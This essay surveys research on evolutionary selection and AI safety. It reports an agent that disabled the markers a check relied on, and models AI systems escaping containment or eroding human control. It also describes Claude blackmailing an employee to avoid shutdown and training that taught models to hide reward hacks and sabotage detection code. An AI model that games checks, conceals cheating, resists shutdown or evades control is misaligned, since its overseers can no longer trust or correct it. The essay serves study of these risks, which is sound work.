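If capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2, only a fully capable and fully deceptive program can reach the maximum of 12. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 10. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, honest programs will make up only about 1% of the total after 25 generations.

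This result depends on deceptive programs being fitter than honest ones. Suppose evaluators withdraw all computing power from any deceptive program they catch. If they catch a fraction $q$ of them, the average fitness of deceptive programs is $12(1-q)$. This is below the honest programs' 10 when $q$ exceeds one in six, so selection can favour honesty even if evaluators don't catch every deceptive program. But a type of deceptive program that they catch only one time in ten has an average fitness of 10.8, so it would still spread.

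The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a more capable program may well be better at deceiving people. The model also leaves out communication and strategic behaviour among AIs, AIs' responses to what people do, and the merging of code from different lines. Harris acknowledges these omissions and calls his conclusions provisional.

### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. A program that counts correct answers can't be charmed the way a person might be. He accepts that systems could still reward hack, raising a score without achieving what it was supposed to measure. He claims only that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

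Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix a fault in its own agents. The fault was that, when its input was very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result and wrote them out as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An automatic check then scored each agent from 0 to 2, giving a 2 to agents that used real tools throughout and never imitated them.

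One agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could not detect the fault, which was still there. Another agent made real progress on the problem, for instance by deleting claims about tools it hadn't used, but scored only 1.67. Selecting by score would have favored the agent that disabled the check.

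No human judgement went into these scores, and the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that reward hacking was more frequent when they didn't hide it. We can't tell whether the agent with the perfect score was trying to cheat, though its change would have earned the same score either way. A comment in the altered code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which could be an innocent way to tidy up a log.

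This weakens the case for objective criteria as a protection against deception. Even when people don't do the scoring, someone still reads the scores and acts on them, so an agent whose records look clean when they aren't can mislead that person as well as the check. Objective criteria work best when the score is itself the goal, as in FunSearch's grid problem, but honesty has no equally direct score.

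Ordinary software has the same problem. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that a single edit can pass the tests while violating the software's intended behaviour. Better tests would catch more of these edits, but there is a limit to what testing can guarantee. Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves related limits for self-modifying AI, and argues that searching through many candidates doesn't avoid them if whatever proposes the candidates can adapt to the test. These limits apply to tests that must work in every case, so a test can still be reliable for a restricted class of programs.

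### Faster towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to separate speed from direction. Each individual in the model chooses one of two actions. The environment determines which action succeeds in each generation, and only the individuals who chose it reproduce. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. If they all chose it, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed.

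A lineage in which a fraction $f$ choose the first action, when the best fraction is $p$, loses some growth in each generation. Lo and Zhao call this loss regret, and it equals

$$R_p(f) = p\,\bigl(\log p - \log f\bigr) + (1-p)\,\bigl(\log(1-p) - \log(1-f)\bigr)$$

Regret is zero when $f = p$. For small errors, doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret.

In their main example, the best fraction changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Everyone else has a regret of 0.081, which means that their lineage grows about 8% less per generation than it could. The table compares three ways for the population to adapt:

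| Mechanism | What happens to the unadapted lineage | Generations to cut regret to 1% of its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour stays fixed, and better-adapted individuals gradually replace it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and offspring inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, it also tries a variant that closes up to half of the remaining gap | 6.2 |

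Darwinian adaptation is slow because a rare type has to spread. A type with a growth advantage of 0.081 per generation takes about 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. Lamarckian adaptation improves the whole unadapted lineage at once. But if learning closes only 1% of the gap in each generation, it takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian adaptation.

So far, learning and search have both moved towards the right answer. Theorem 5 in Lo and Zhao's paper covers an evaluator with a misspecified target. Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.5. The agents approach 0.5 at the same long-run rate as they would have approached 0.6. By the evaluator's measure, their regret vanishes, but their true regret settles at

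$$R_{0.6}(0.5) = 0.6\log 1.2 + 0.4\log 0.8 \approx 0.020$$

per generation. The loss compounds, so after 100 generations at this level the lineage is only about 13% of the size it could have been. Trying more variants in each generation brings the agents to 0.5 sooner, but it doesn't reduce the 0.020.

The evaluator's wrong target of 0.5 still helps here, because it is closer to the true value of 0.6 than the original 0.4 was. If the evaluator's target were 0.3, the agents' true regret would rise from 0.081 to 0.192 while the evaluator's scores for them kept improving. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also shows that a system's true score can fall because a proxy differs from the real objective, even if the system never modifies its own goals.

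### How blind selection corrects a guided search

In Lo and Zhao's model, the population as a whole eventually recovers from the evaluator's mistake. The few individuals who already had the right behaviour keep it, and the error in the evaluator's target doesn't affect selection, because reproduction depends on which actions succeed and not on the evaluator's score.

But the correction is slow. In the example with a target of 0.5, the correctly behaving lineage has a growth advantage of about 0.020 per generation. If it starts at one in 10,000, it takes roughly 450 generations to reach half the population and 560 to reach 90%, whereas the agents get most of the way to the wrong target in about six generations.

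Smaller mistakes do less harm, so they last longer. With a target of 0.59, the correct lineage has an advantage of only about 0.0002 per generation and would need more than 40,000 generations to reach half the population.

This recovery also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Some individuals must have the right behaviour from the start, because the model has no mutation to create it. They must also be unaffected by the evaluator, whereas a company would probably apply the same evaluator to all its systems. And the outcomes that drive reproduction must be the ones people care about. In the model, the best behaviour is the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. If AI systems reproduced without human control, selection on real outcomes would favour whatever helped them spread, which could be worse than the evaluator's mistake.

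Harris's model has no such correction. People set fitness directly, so if they misjudge a program, selection acts on their mistake. In the other model, a flawed evaluator misdirects variation, but selection still follows real outcomes.

Developers therefore need a source of feedback that doesn't share the main evaluator's errors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a fixed evaluation bias may repeatedly favour unsafe updates. Changing the evaluator can make results hard to compare, because it changes the standard for later candidates. The paper suggests using independent tests and overlapping versions of the evaluator to keep results comparable.

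Some evidence suggests that selecting on a score need not make reward hacking worse. AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own code, keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests agents from this process on 38 cases of a kind not used in selection. The starting agent reward hacked in 55% of them, a later agent in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. The sample is small, with the two later agents differing by only three cases, and the researchers couldn't identify which changes had reduced the hacking.

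Hiding the evaluation can't fully explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues also hid their check, and their agents could still change the log it relied on. A hidden test offers little protection if the system being tested can alter the evidence the test uses.

Faster search also leaves people less time to notice a wrong target. In Lo and Zhao's example with a correct target, trying ten variants in each generation instead of one cuts the adaptation time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. If the target were wrong, the same extra search would bring the agents to it sooner. The agents choose how many variants to try, but people who control computing power can influence that choice by making search more expensive. An agent that minimises its costs then tries the same number of variants or fewer.

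Lo and Zhao suggest limiting the scale of autonomous search, or pausing self-improvement, if people can't evaluate the changes quickly enough. Their model may understate the need for this, because it holds the agents' learning ability fixed. Systems that got better at improving themselves could leave people less time with each generation.

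## Would selection defeat attempts to control autonomous AI?

Limiting or pausing an AI's search for improvements only works while people control the computers it runs on. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser whom Landry mentors, consider an AI that no longer needs people, with machines running the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply their own replacement parts. They argue that no control system, even one built into the AI, could keep it safe for people indefinitely, because natural selection would work against the controls.

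They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material of the machines. It has five steps:

1. A self-maintaining AI is a changing population. Its parts wear out and need replacing, and both the parts and the code they store vary.
2. Whatever helps parts or code persist becomes more common, even if nobody, including the AI, has computed the effect.
3. A controller can detect, predict and correct only a small fraction of the AI's effects on the world.
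4. Machines need different physical conditions from people, so many of the effects that help machines persist would harm us.
5. Selection therefore favours the harmful effects that the controller fails to correct, and these build up until people can't survive.

Landry and Ellen don't think this evolution would be random or slow. An AI that keeps learning also keeps writing new code, most of it for a purpose, so selection doesn't depend on lucky copying mistakes. The AI can also send useful code around the world in seconds, much as bacteria pass genes to their neighbours. Ellen (2025) says in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that people overlook this when they expect machine evolution to be slow because biological evolution was slow.

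Suppose an AI writes a factory scheduling program to save electricity, and the program unintentionally delays safety inspections. Factories that run it produce more, so they build more factories, which run it too. The electricity savings came from guided variation and the inspection delays from blind variation, but selection spread both. Intelligence therefore doesn't prevent selection on side effects, but it could help a controller find the fault and fix every factory in an afternoon.

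### Would a self-maintaining AI evolve?

Computers copy information so accurately that an AI may not seem like a changing population. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, considers tiny self-copying machines. Designers could encrypt the building instructions so that an error in copying a single bit would scramble all of them instead of producing a slightly different machine. Offspring wouldn't inherit ordinary assembly mistakes either, because each new machine would receive the original instructions.

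Machines might still pass on some assembly mistakes to their copies. For example, a robot arm with a missing atom might build other arms with the same atom missing. But Yudkowsky expects such mistakes to make hardly any difference to how fast the machines reproduce. In his example, the altered machine copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. If one machine in a billion had this advantage, its descendants would take about 95,000 years to reach half the population, even if the machines could keep doubling for that long.

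Ellen accepts that a computer can easily repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. But he argues that a learning system has to change its own code to cope with new conditions, so a stored copy can't show which changes are errors. This is a good argument about what the AI learns, but not about what it could keep fixed. For example, it might store its goals and safety checks in read-only memory and update only its factual knowledge. Nobody knows whether goals and knowledge can be separated cleanly, and in today's neural networks the same weights hold both.

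Ellen argues that a single AI in charge of everything could evolve even without competitors, because its parts would still compete. This argument is weaker for hardware, because a part that lasts longer doesn't pass on its long life. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with stars. If one star happens to burn longer than another, future stars don't inherit its long life. Similarly, a chip that lasts twenty years because of a lucky flaw doesn't pass that flaw to the next chip, which is made from the same blueprint as before. Ellen's argument works better for software, because a program that runs in more places can directly cause more copies of itself.

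Selection takes place even within a single system, such as the human body. Cells mutate, and those that divide too fast can outgrow their neighbours and become cancer. Yet elephants, which have far more cells than mice, don't get correspondingly more cancer. They have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one. So an enormous population of parts can evidently be controlled.

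Landry and Ellen have a strong answer to this. Elephants have these defences because elephants with weaker ones left fewer offspring. But a control that protects people would use a self-maintaining AI's resources without helping it persist, so selection would tend to remove it. Their argument therefore depends on whether protecting people could, on balance, help the AI persist.

The answer also depends on how strong selection is. Ellen argues that AI would fail to evolve only if none of its quadrillions of variants ever had any advantage. This shows that some selection would occur, but not that it would be strong. A new mutation with a small advantage $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of size $N$, and takes roughly $2\ln N / s$ generations if it does. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and takes about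 768 generations. With a 0.0003% advantage, the chance is about 0.0006% and the time is about 7.7 million generations.

Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations need accurate inheritance, large differences in reproduction and frequent replacement, all sustained over many generations. But a commenter on his essay notes that evolution can be dangerous without producing anything complex. If self-copying machines kept multiplying until a separate circuit stopped them, a machine whose offspring lacked a working circuit would have about a million descendants after 20 doublings. Weak selection is a good reason to doubt that elaborate weapons would evolve by accident, but it gives little assurance that safeguards would last.

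### Does a controller have to predict everything?

Ellen compares a controller's feedback loop with evolution's. A controller reads its sensors, computes a response and acts on the world. Evolutionary feedback needs no computation and passes through every physical interaction between the machines and their surroundings. He concludes that a controller can't overcome evolution everywhere, even if evolution seems less intelligent.

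A controller may be unable to predict every effect, but it can still limit the result. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without detecting what changed the temperature. A controller that measured temperature, oxygen and poisons where people live could likewise shut down nearby factories whenever a reading went out of range, even if it couldn't identify the code responsible.

This approach works poorly for harms that nobody thinks to measure. Companies began selling CFCs, a family of refrigerants, around 1930, and chemists didn't realise until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then restricted them in time to avoid most of the damage. A controller could be as lucky, but would have less time to act in a faster-growing industry.

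Landry and Ellen also ask what would correct the controller's own errors, and what would correct that corrector. Engineers usually handle this with redundancy. If three controllers vote and each independently makes a mistake once in a thousand decisions, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. Three copies of one controller wouldn't achieve this, because their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

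AI systems and people do have different physical needs. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, chip factories use toxic chemicals, and machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill us. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that we need. But different needs don't automatically make harm an advantage. If a controller cuts the power to any factory that poisons a river, poisoning rivers no longer helps a factory persist. Selection favours the harm only where the controller fails to notice it or can't act.

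### How long would it take?

Ellen thinks that human extinction would follow within a few hundred years at most. He supports this partly by extrapolating energy use, which has grown roughly exponentially for centuries. If it kept growing at that rate, in less than 400 years waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. The extrapolation shows that the growth can't continue on Earth, but not how quickly selection would wear down a control system, which Ellen acknowledges he hasn't calculated.

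The missing estimate could change the conclusion. Suppose a harmful variant starts as one copy in a billion and gains 1% on its rivals in each generation. It needs about 2,070 generations to reach half the population. That takes less than six years for software that copies itself daily, but more than 10,000 years for hardware with a five-year lifespan, leaving the controller many chances to notice.

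Landry and Ellen are right that a safeguard that burdens a self-maintaining AI without benefiting it will tend to erode. To prove that control is impossible, they would also have to show that safeguards erode faster than a controller can repair them.

### When containment selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a more limited claim, which doesn't require AI systems to run their own mines and factories. In their ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves without human control, perhaps on ordinary computers. Boudry quotes their argument that any containment measure that isn't completely effective will select for the ability to get around it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

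Suppose defenders regularly delete rogue copies of an AI from the internet. Each sweep removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that have a trick for hiding, and the survivors multiply back to a million before the next sweep. If 100 of the first million copies can hide, these copies make up 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three.

Imperfect containment can still work, because a population dies out if each copy leaves fewer than one surviving copy on average. Suppose each rogue copy makes three more before defenders remove it, and defenders catch 70% of the new ones before they replicate. Each copy then leaves 0.9 successors on average, and an outbreak of 1,000 copies will total about 10,000 before it ends. If one copy in 100,000 accidentally gains the ability to hide, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one copy gains it. If defenders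 catch 90% instead, the total falls to about 1,400 copies and the chance to 1.4%. Stricter containment increases the advantage of a copy that can hide, but makes such a copy less likely to appear.

Doctors use similar reasoning when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in a million resists the second, only one in a trillion should resist both.

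These calculations assume that the means of escape arise blindly. If an AI can study the defences for gaps, one copy in a hundred might find a way past them, and even the stricter containment would almost certainly fail. Several defences would also help less if a single trick, such as stealing an administrator's password, got past all of them.

### Parasites that nobody designed

The best-known digital example of open-ended selection is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Tierra was a virtual computer in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that could copy itself. The system occasionally made random changes to the programs, and it deleted programs as the memory filled up.

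Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. These parasites had lost their copying instructions and used those of neighbouring programs, and their short length made them quick to copy. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that host programs then evolved resistance, and that "hyperparasites" that exploited the parasites also evolved. Nobody had selected for any of this, and the programs did it without intelligence, just as the rabies virus does when it changes the behaviour of the animals it infects.

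Tierra shows that freeloading can evolve when programs copy themselves freely, but it is weaker evidence that the same would happen on ordinary computers. Ray designed its programming language so that randomly altered programs would often still run, whereas random changes to most software break it. The parasites also could not spread beyond Tierra, because their instructions worked only inside it.

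*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes an experiment that is closer to a test of containment, using Avida, a later system of the same kind. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

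Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then used the same kind of random inputs in the test as in the main environment. The programs then evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds within each lineage in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

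The programs evolved to evade the test without any intention to deceive. But Ofria could regain control because he could inspect and delete anything in Avida. Defenders could do neither with copies of an AI on strangers' computers.

### Have arms races ended in catastrophe?

Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eliminate, noting that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But he expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between malware and antivirus software. Some computer viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. He thinks docile AI systems would help people hunt down the feral ones.

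Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He thinks a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very unlikely.

The record of malware is reassuring about the attackers we have faced so far. People have written nearly all malware, so each new strain has needed a programmer. An AI that could find new weaknesses by itself wouldn't need one, though defenders could use similar systems to find and fix the same weaknesses. We can't tell from past experience which side would gain more.

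The comparison with parasites also has exceptions. A fungus that people spread around the world has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because the amphibians had never encountered it. Boudry himself mentions that early humans wiped out several large animal species, but he argues that these animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI.

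The two sides also disagree about how close such an arms race is. Müller and colleagues note that current AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions, though not as a result of evolution. Their original paper asked whether we are approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been adapting to spread in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was about precaution, because people knew before the pandemic the routes by which new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated them more strictly.

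A reader commenting on Boudry's essay offers another reason for optimism. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they inherited traits that people bred into their ancestors. An escaped AI might similarly remain docile. How long this would last depends on how much docility reduces its chances of surviving and replicating.

### Why harsher penalties can backfire

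*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models a population of AI systems in which each system either helps people, which uses up some of its resources, or uses all of them to copy itself. People try to control the population by reducing the number of copies a system can make if they judge it to be self-directed.

They compare four types of system. Self-directed systems ignore people's wishes, compliant ones really help, display types only appear to help, and escape types copy themselves where people can't stop them. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping costs a system 10% of its copies, keeping up appearances costs 15% and escaping costs 20%. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table shows how many copies each type makes, as a percentage of the number it could make with no costs or penalties:

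| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 30% | 73.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 90% | 19.0 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

Compliant systems win only at the middle penalty. More generally, let $c$ be the cost of helping, $d$ the cost of the cheaper way of avoiding penalties, and $\epsilon$ the error rate. Selection favours compliance when the penalty $\pi$ satisfies

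$$\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon} < \pi < \frac{d-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

With the numbers above, selection favors compliant systems only if the penalty is between 12.3% and 55.6%. Below the lower limit, a self-directed system loses less to penalties than it would lose by helping. The upper limit exists because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. Display and escape types take a fixed loss to avoid all penalties, so a harsher penalty hurts compliant systems without affecting those two types.

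The most effective penalty in this example is only about 17%. At that level, self-directed and display types do equally badly, and compliant systems have their largest lead. Any harsher penalty reduces that lead.

Better evaluation can remove the upper limit on the penalty. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, compliant systems win even when the penalty is 100%. But if systems give up only 5% by appearing to help, compared with 10% by really helping, no penalty is enough for compliant systems to win. This case may be more realistic, since pretending to have done a job is often easier than doing it. Evaluators then have to make pretending harder, for example by checking results that are hard to fake.

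Even genuine compliance may not last once people lose control of copying. If helping people reduces the number of copies a system makes by 5% per generation, and people treat all systems alike, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao suggest that 50 AI generations could pass in a single human generation. Domesticated habits could therefore persist for a while after an escape, as they do in feral dogs, but eventually disappear.

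Lo and Zhao also argue that protecting people could benefit an AI lineage even without penalties. Copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop all of them. Suppose people restart only the copies that have been helping them. A lineage that never helps will die out at the first shared failure, while one that always helps will grow slowly between failures. If a failure has probability $p$ in each generation and helping reduces a copy's reproduction by a fraction $c$, the lineage grows fastest when a share $p/c$ of its copies help. For example, if $p$ is 5% and $c$ is 10%, it grows fastest when half of its copies help.

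Landry and Ellen assume this kind of benefit is absent, and it weakens as AI systems learn to repair themselves. In the model, an AI that depends entirely on people for repairs can't drive the human population to zero, because as people decline, the AI becomes more vulnerable to failures. An AI that can repair itself well enough can keep growing as people disappear. People also have to keep putting effort into checking which systems deserve help, even though everyone shares the benefits. Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the numbers involved.

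### Who may copy an AI?

Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control "needs to be absolute and complete", because Müller and colleagues think that under anything less, selection will favour systems that escape. But developers have already published the weights of many capable models, and nobody can recall every copy. Absolute control is therefore possible only for unreleased models, or for the most capable ones, which need large amounts of specialised hardware.

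Rana and Singh would decide which systems need such control by looking for a complete evolutionary loop. Their assessment covers five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls affect which variants survive
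- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

An agent can change a great deal while its model's weights stay the same. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. They would ask "Can this system become a lineage?" instead of how capable a model is.

They also propose conditions for release. An agent shouldn't be able to acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and it would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations. Each version would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. This resembles Yudkowsky's encrypted instructions, since computers that checked the signature would not run an altered copy, but computers whose owners had turned the check off still could.

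Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are rules that a system either meets or doesn't. A useful addition would be the average number of surviving copies that each copy makes in a realistic test network with active defenders. If that number were well below one, an outbreak would probably die out, provided the system didn't behave differently during the test.

The proposed lineage records could help with that problem. Developers would record changes to an agent's prompts, memories, tools and settings between versions, so that investigators could compare a suspicious system with its ancestors, as Ofria did in Avida. Copies that escaped would leave no such records, so investigators would have to reconstruct their ancestry from the code, as biologists do with viruses.

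## How far can developers steer what training produces?

Developers decide how to train their next model, though nobody can recall an earlier one once its weights are public. They can change the examples, the grader and the instructions used in training. They can also restrict which parts of the network each example may change.

If training resembles human evolution, a model may behave well only in situations like those in its training, but if it resembles dog breeding, good behaviour should usually carry over to new situations, as a gentle dog tends to be gentle with strangers. Researchers can test whether good behaviour carries over by training a model in one kind of situation and observing it in another.

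### Examples or reasons?

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave AI systems from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the system learned from the emails that an employee was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some systems, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. Their main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

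The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 cases much like the tests, in which an AI could have reached its goal unethically but didn't. This barely helped. They then generated new answers to the same kind of case, using an extra instruction that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these answers the AI made the same decisions as before but explained its ethical reasons. Training on them worked much better.

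In their most efficient data, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the model for advice, and the model gave a careful answer. The model itself faced no such temptations.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of case, with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More cases with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
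| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The methods differed more in an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, even though its training looked least like the tests. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

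Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail because its safety training had a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas the tests had the model acting by itself with software tools. They suggest that the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

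They then tried to change what the model had absorbed from pretraining. They trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories weren't written to resemble the tests, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

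The plain examples failed in a way that fits the argument from human evolution, since rewarding the right action in one setting did little for behaviour elsewhere. But the advice worked, which supports that argument's critics. Sonnet 4 already had concepts such as consent and legitimate authority, so a small amount of training could connect its behaviour to them. That makes upbringing a closer comparison than natural selection or breeding, neither of which can draw on such concepts. A breeder can keep the dogs that don't bite but can't explain to them why biting is wrong.

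It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The better answers were also more carefully written. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

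Anthropic's later experience has been mixed. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training carries over much further than other training, and that the data that look most relevant can be among the worst. A developer who had measured only blackmail would have thought that training on advice and training on cases with reasons worked equally well.

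### A penalty that taught silence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can use this reasoning to catch reward hacking, because plans to cheat often appear in it. They may also be tempted to penalise the model for what it writes there.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention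 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the signs of hacking track the real number. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them and not mentioned about 11. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the number of unmentioned hacks quadrupled.

The evidence suggests that the penalty led the model to stop mentioning hacks. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. We can't blame the penalty for the rise in hacking itself, which is common when a task rewards it.

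This result supports the sceptics about breeding AI for good behaviour. Like a breeder, Google had complete control of reproduction and chose the selection criterion, but selection changed what the model wrote more effectively than what it did. Developers can avoid this particular mistake by leaving the model's reasoning out of the score, so the result doesn't support the stronger claim that selection will defeat every attempt at control. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

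There are other reasons why a model can cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained models on programming tasks that could be hacked. A model sometimes tried to solve the problem properly in its reasoning and then submitted a hack anyway. This happened more often when they used a larger penalty for straying from the original model, but they base this on only a few runs.

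### Does cheating spread?

Belyaev's foxes raised the question of whether selecting for one trait changes others. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports such a case in language models. MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program with a success signal before any test could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

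The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with imaginary criminals and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

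The researchers largely prevented the spread with a small change: during training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that human-written text links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to break the rules also takes on the character of a rule-breaker. On this account, a model that is allowed to cheat doesn't learn that character by cheating.

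Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open-weight models. They either described the tricks in the instructions while asking the model not to use them, or trained the model beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. When the instructions described the tricks, all four models learned to cheat. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

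Cheating spread to other behaviour much less consistently. The four Olmo runs trained on documents scored between 5.7% and 12.8% on an overall measure of misalignment. Most of the effect came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did in 15% to 65% of trials. Cheating may not explain all of the effect, because the smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where the tricks didn't work. In one version of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned after training.

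Telling the models that cheating was acceptable didn't clearly help either. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the instructions, ranging from forbidding hacks to requesting them. It learned to hack under all six, and the versions that permitted hacking produced the most misalignment on two of the tests. But there was little misalignment to remove, so this was a weak test of the remedy.

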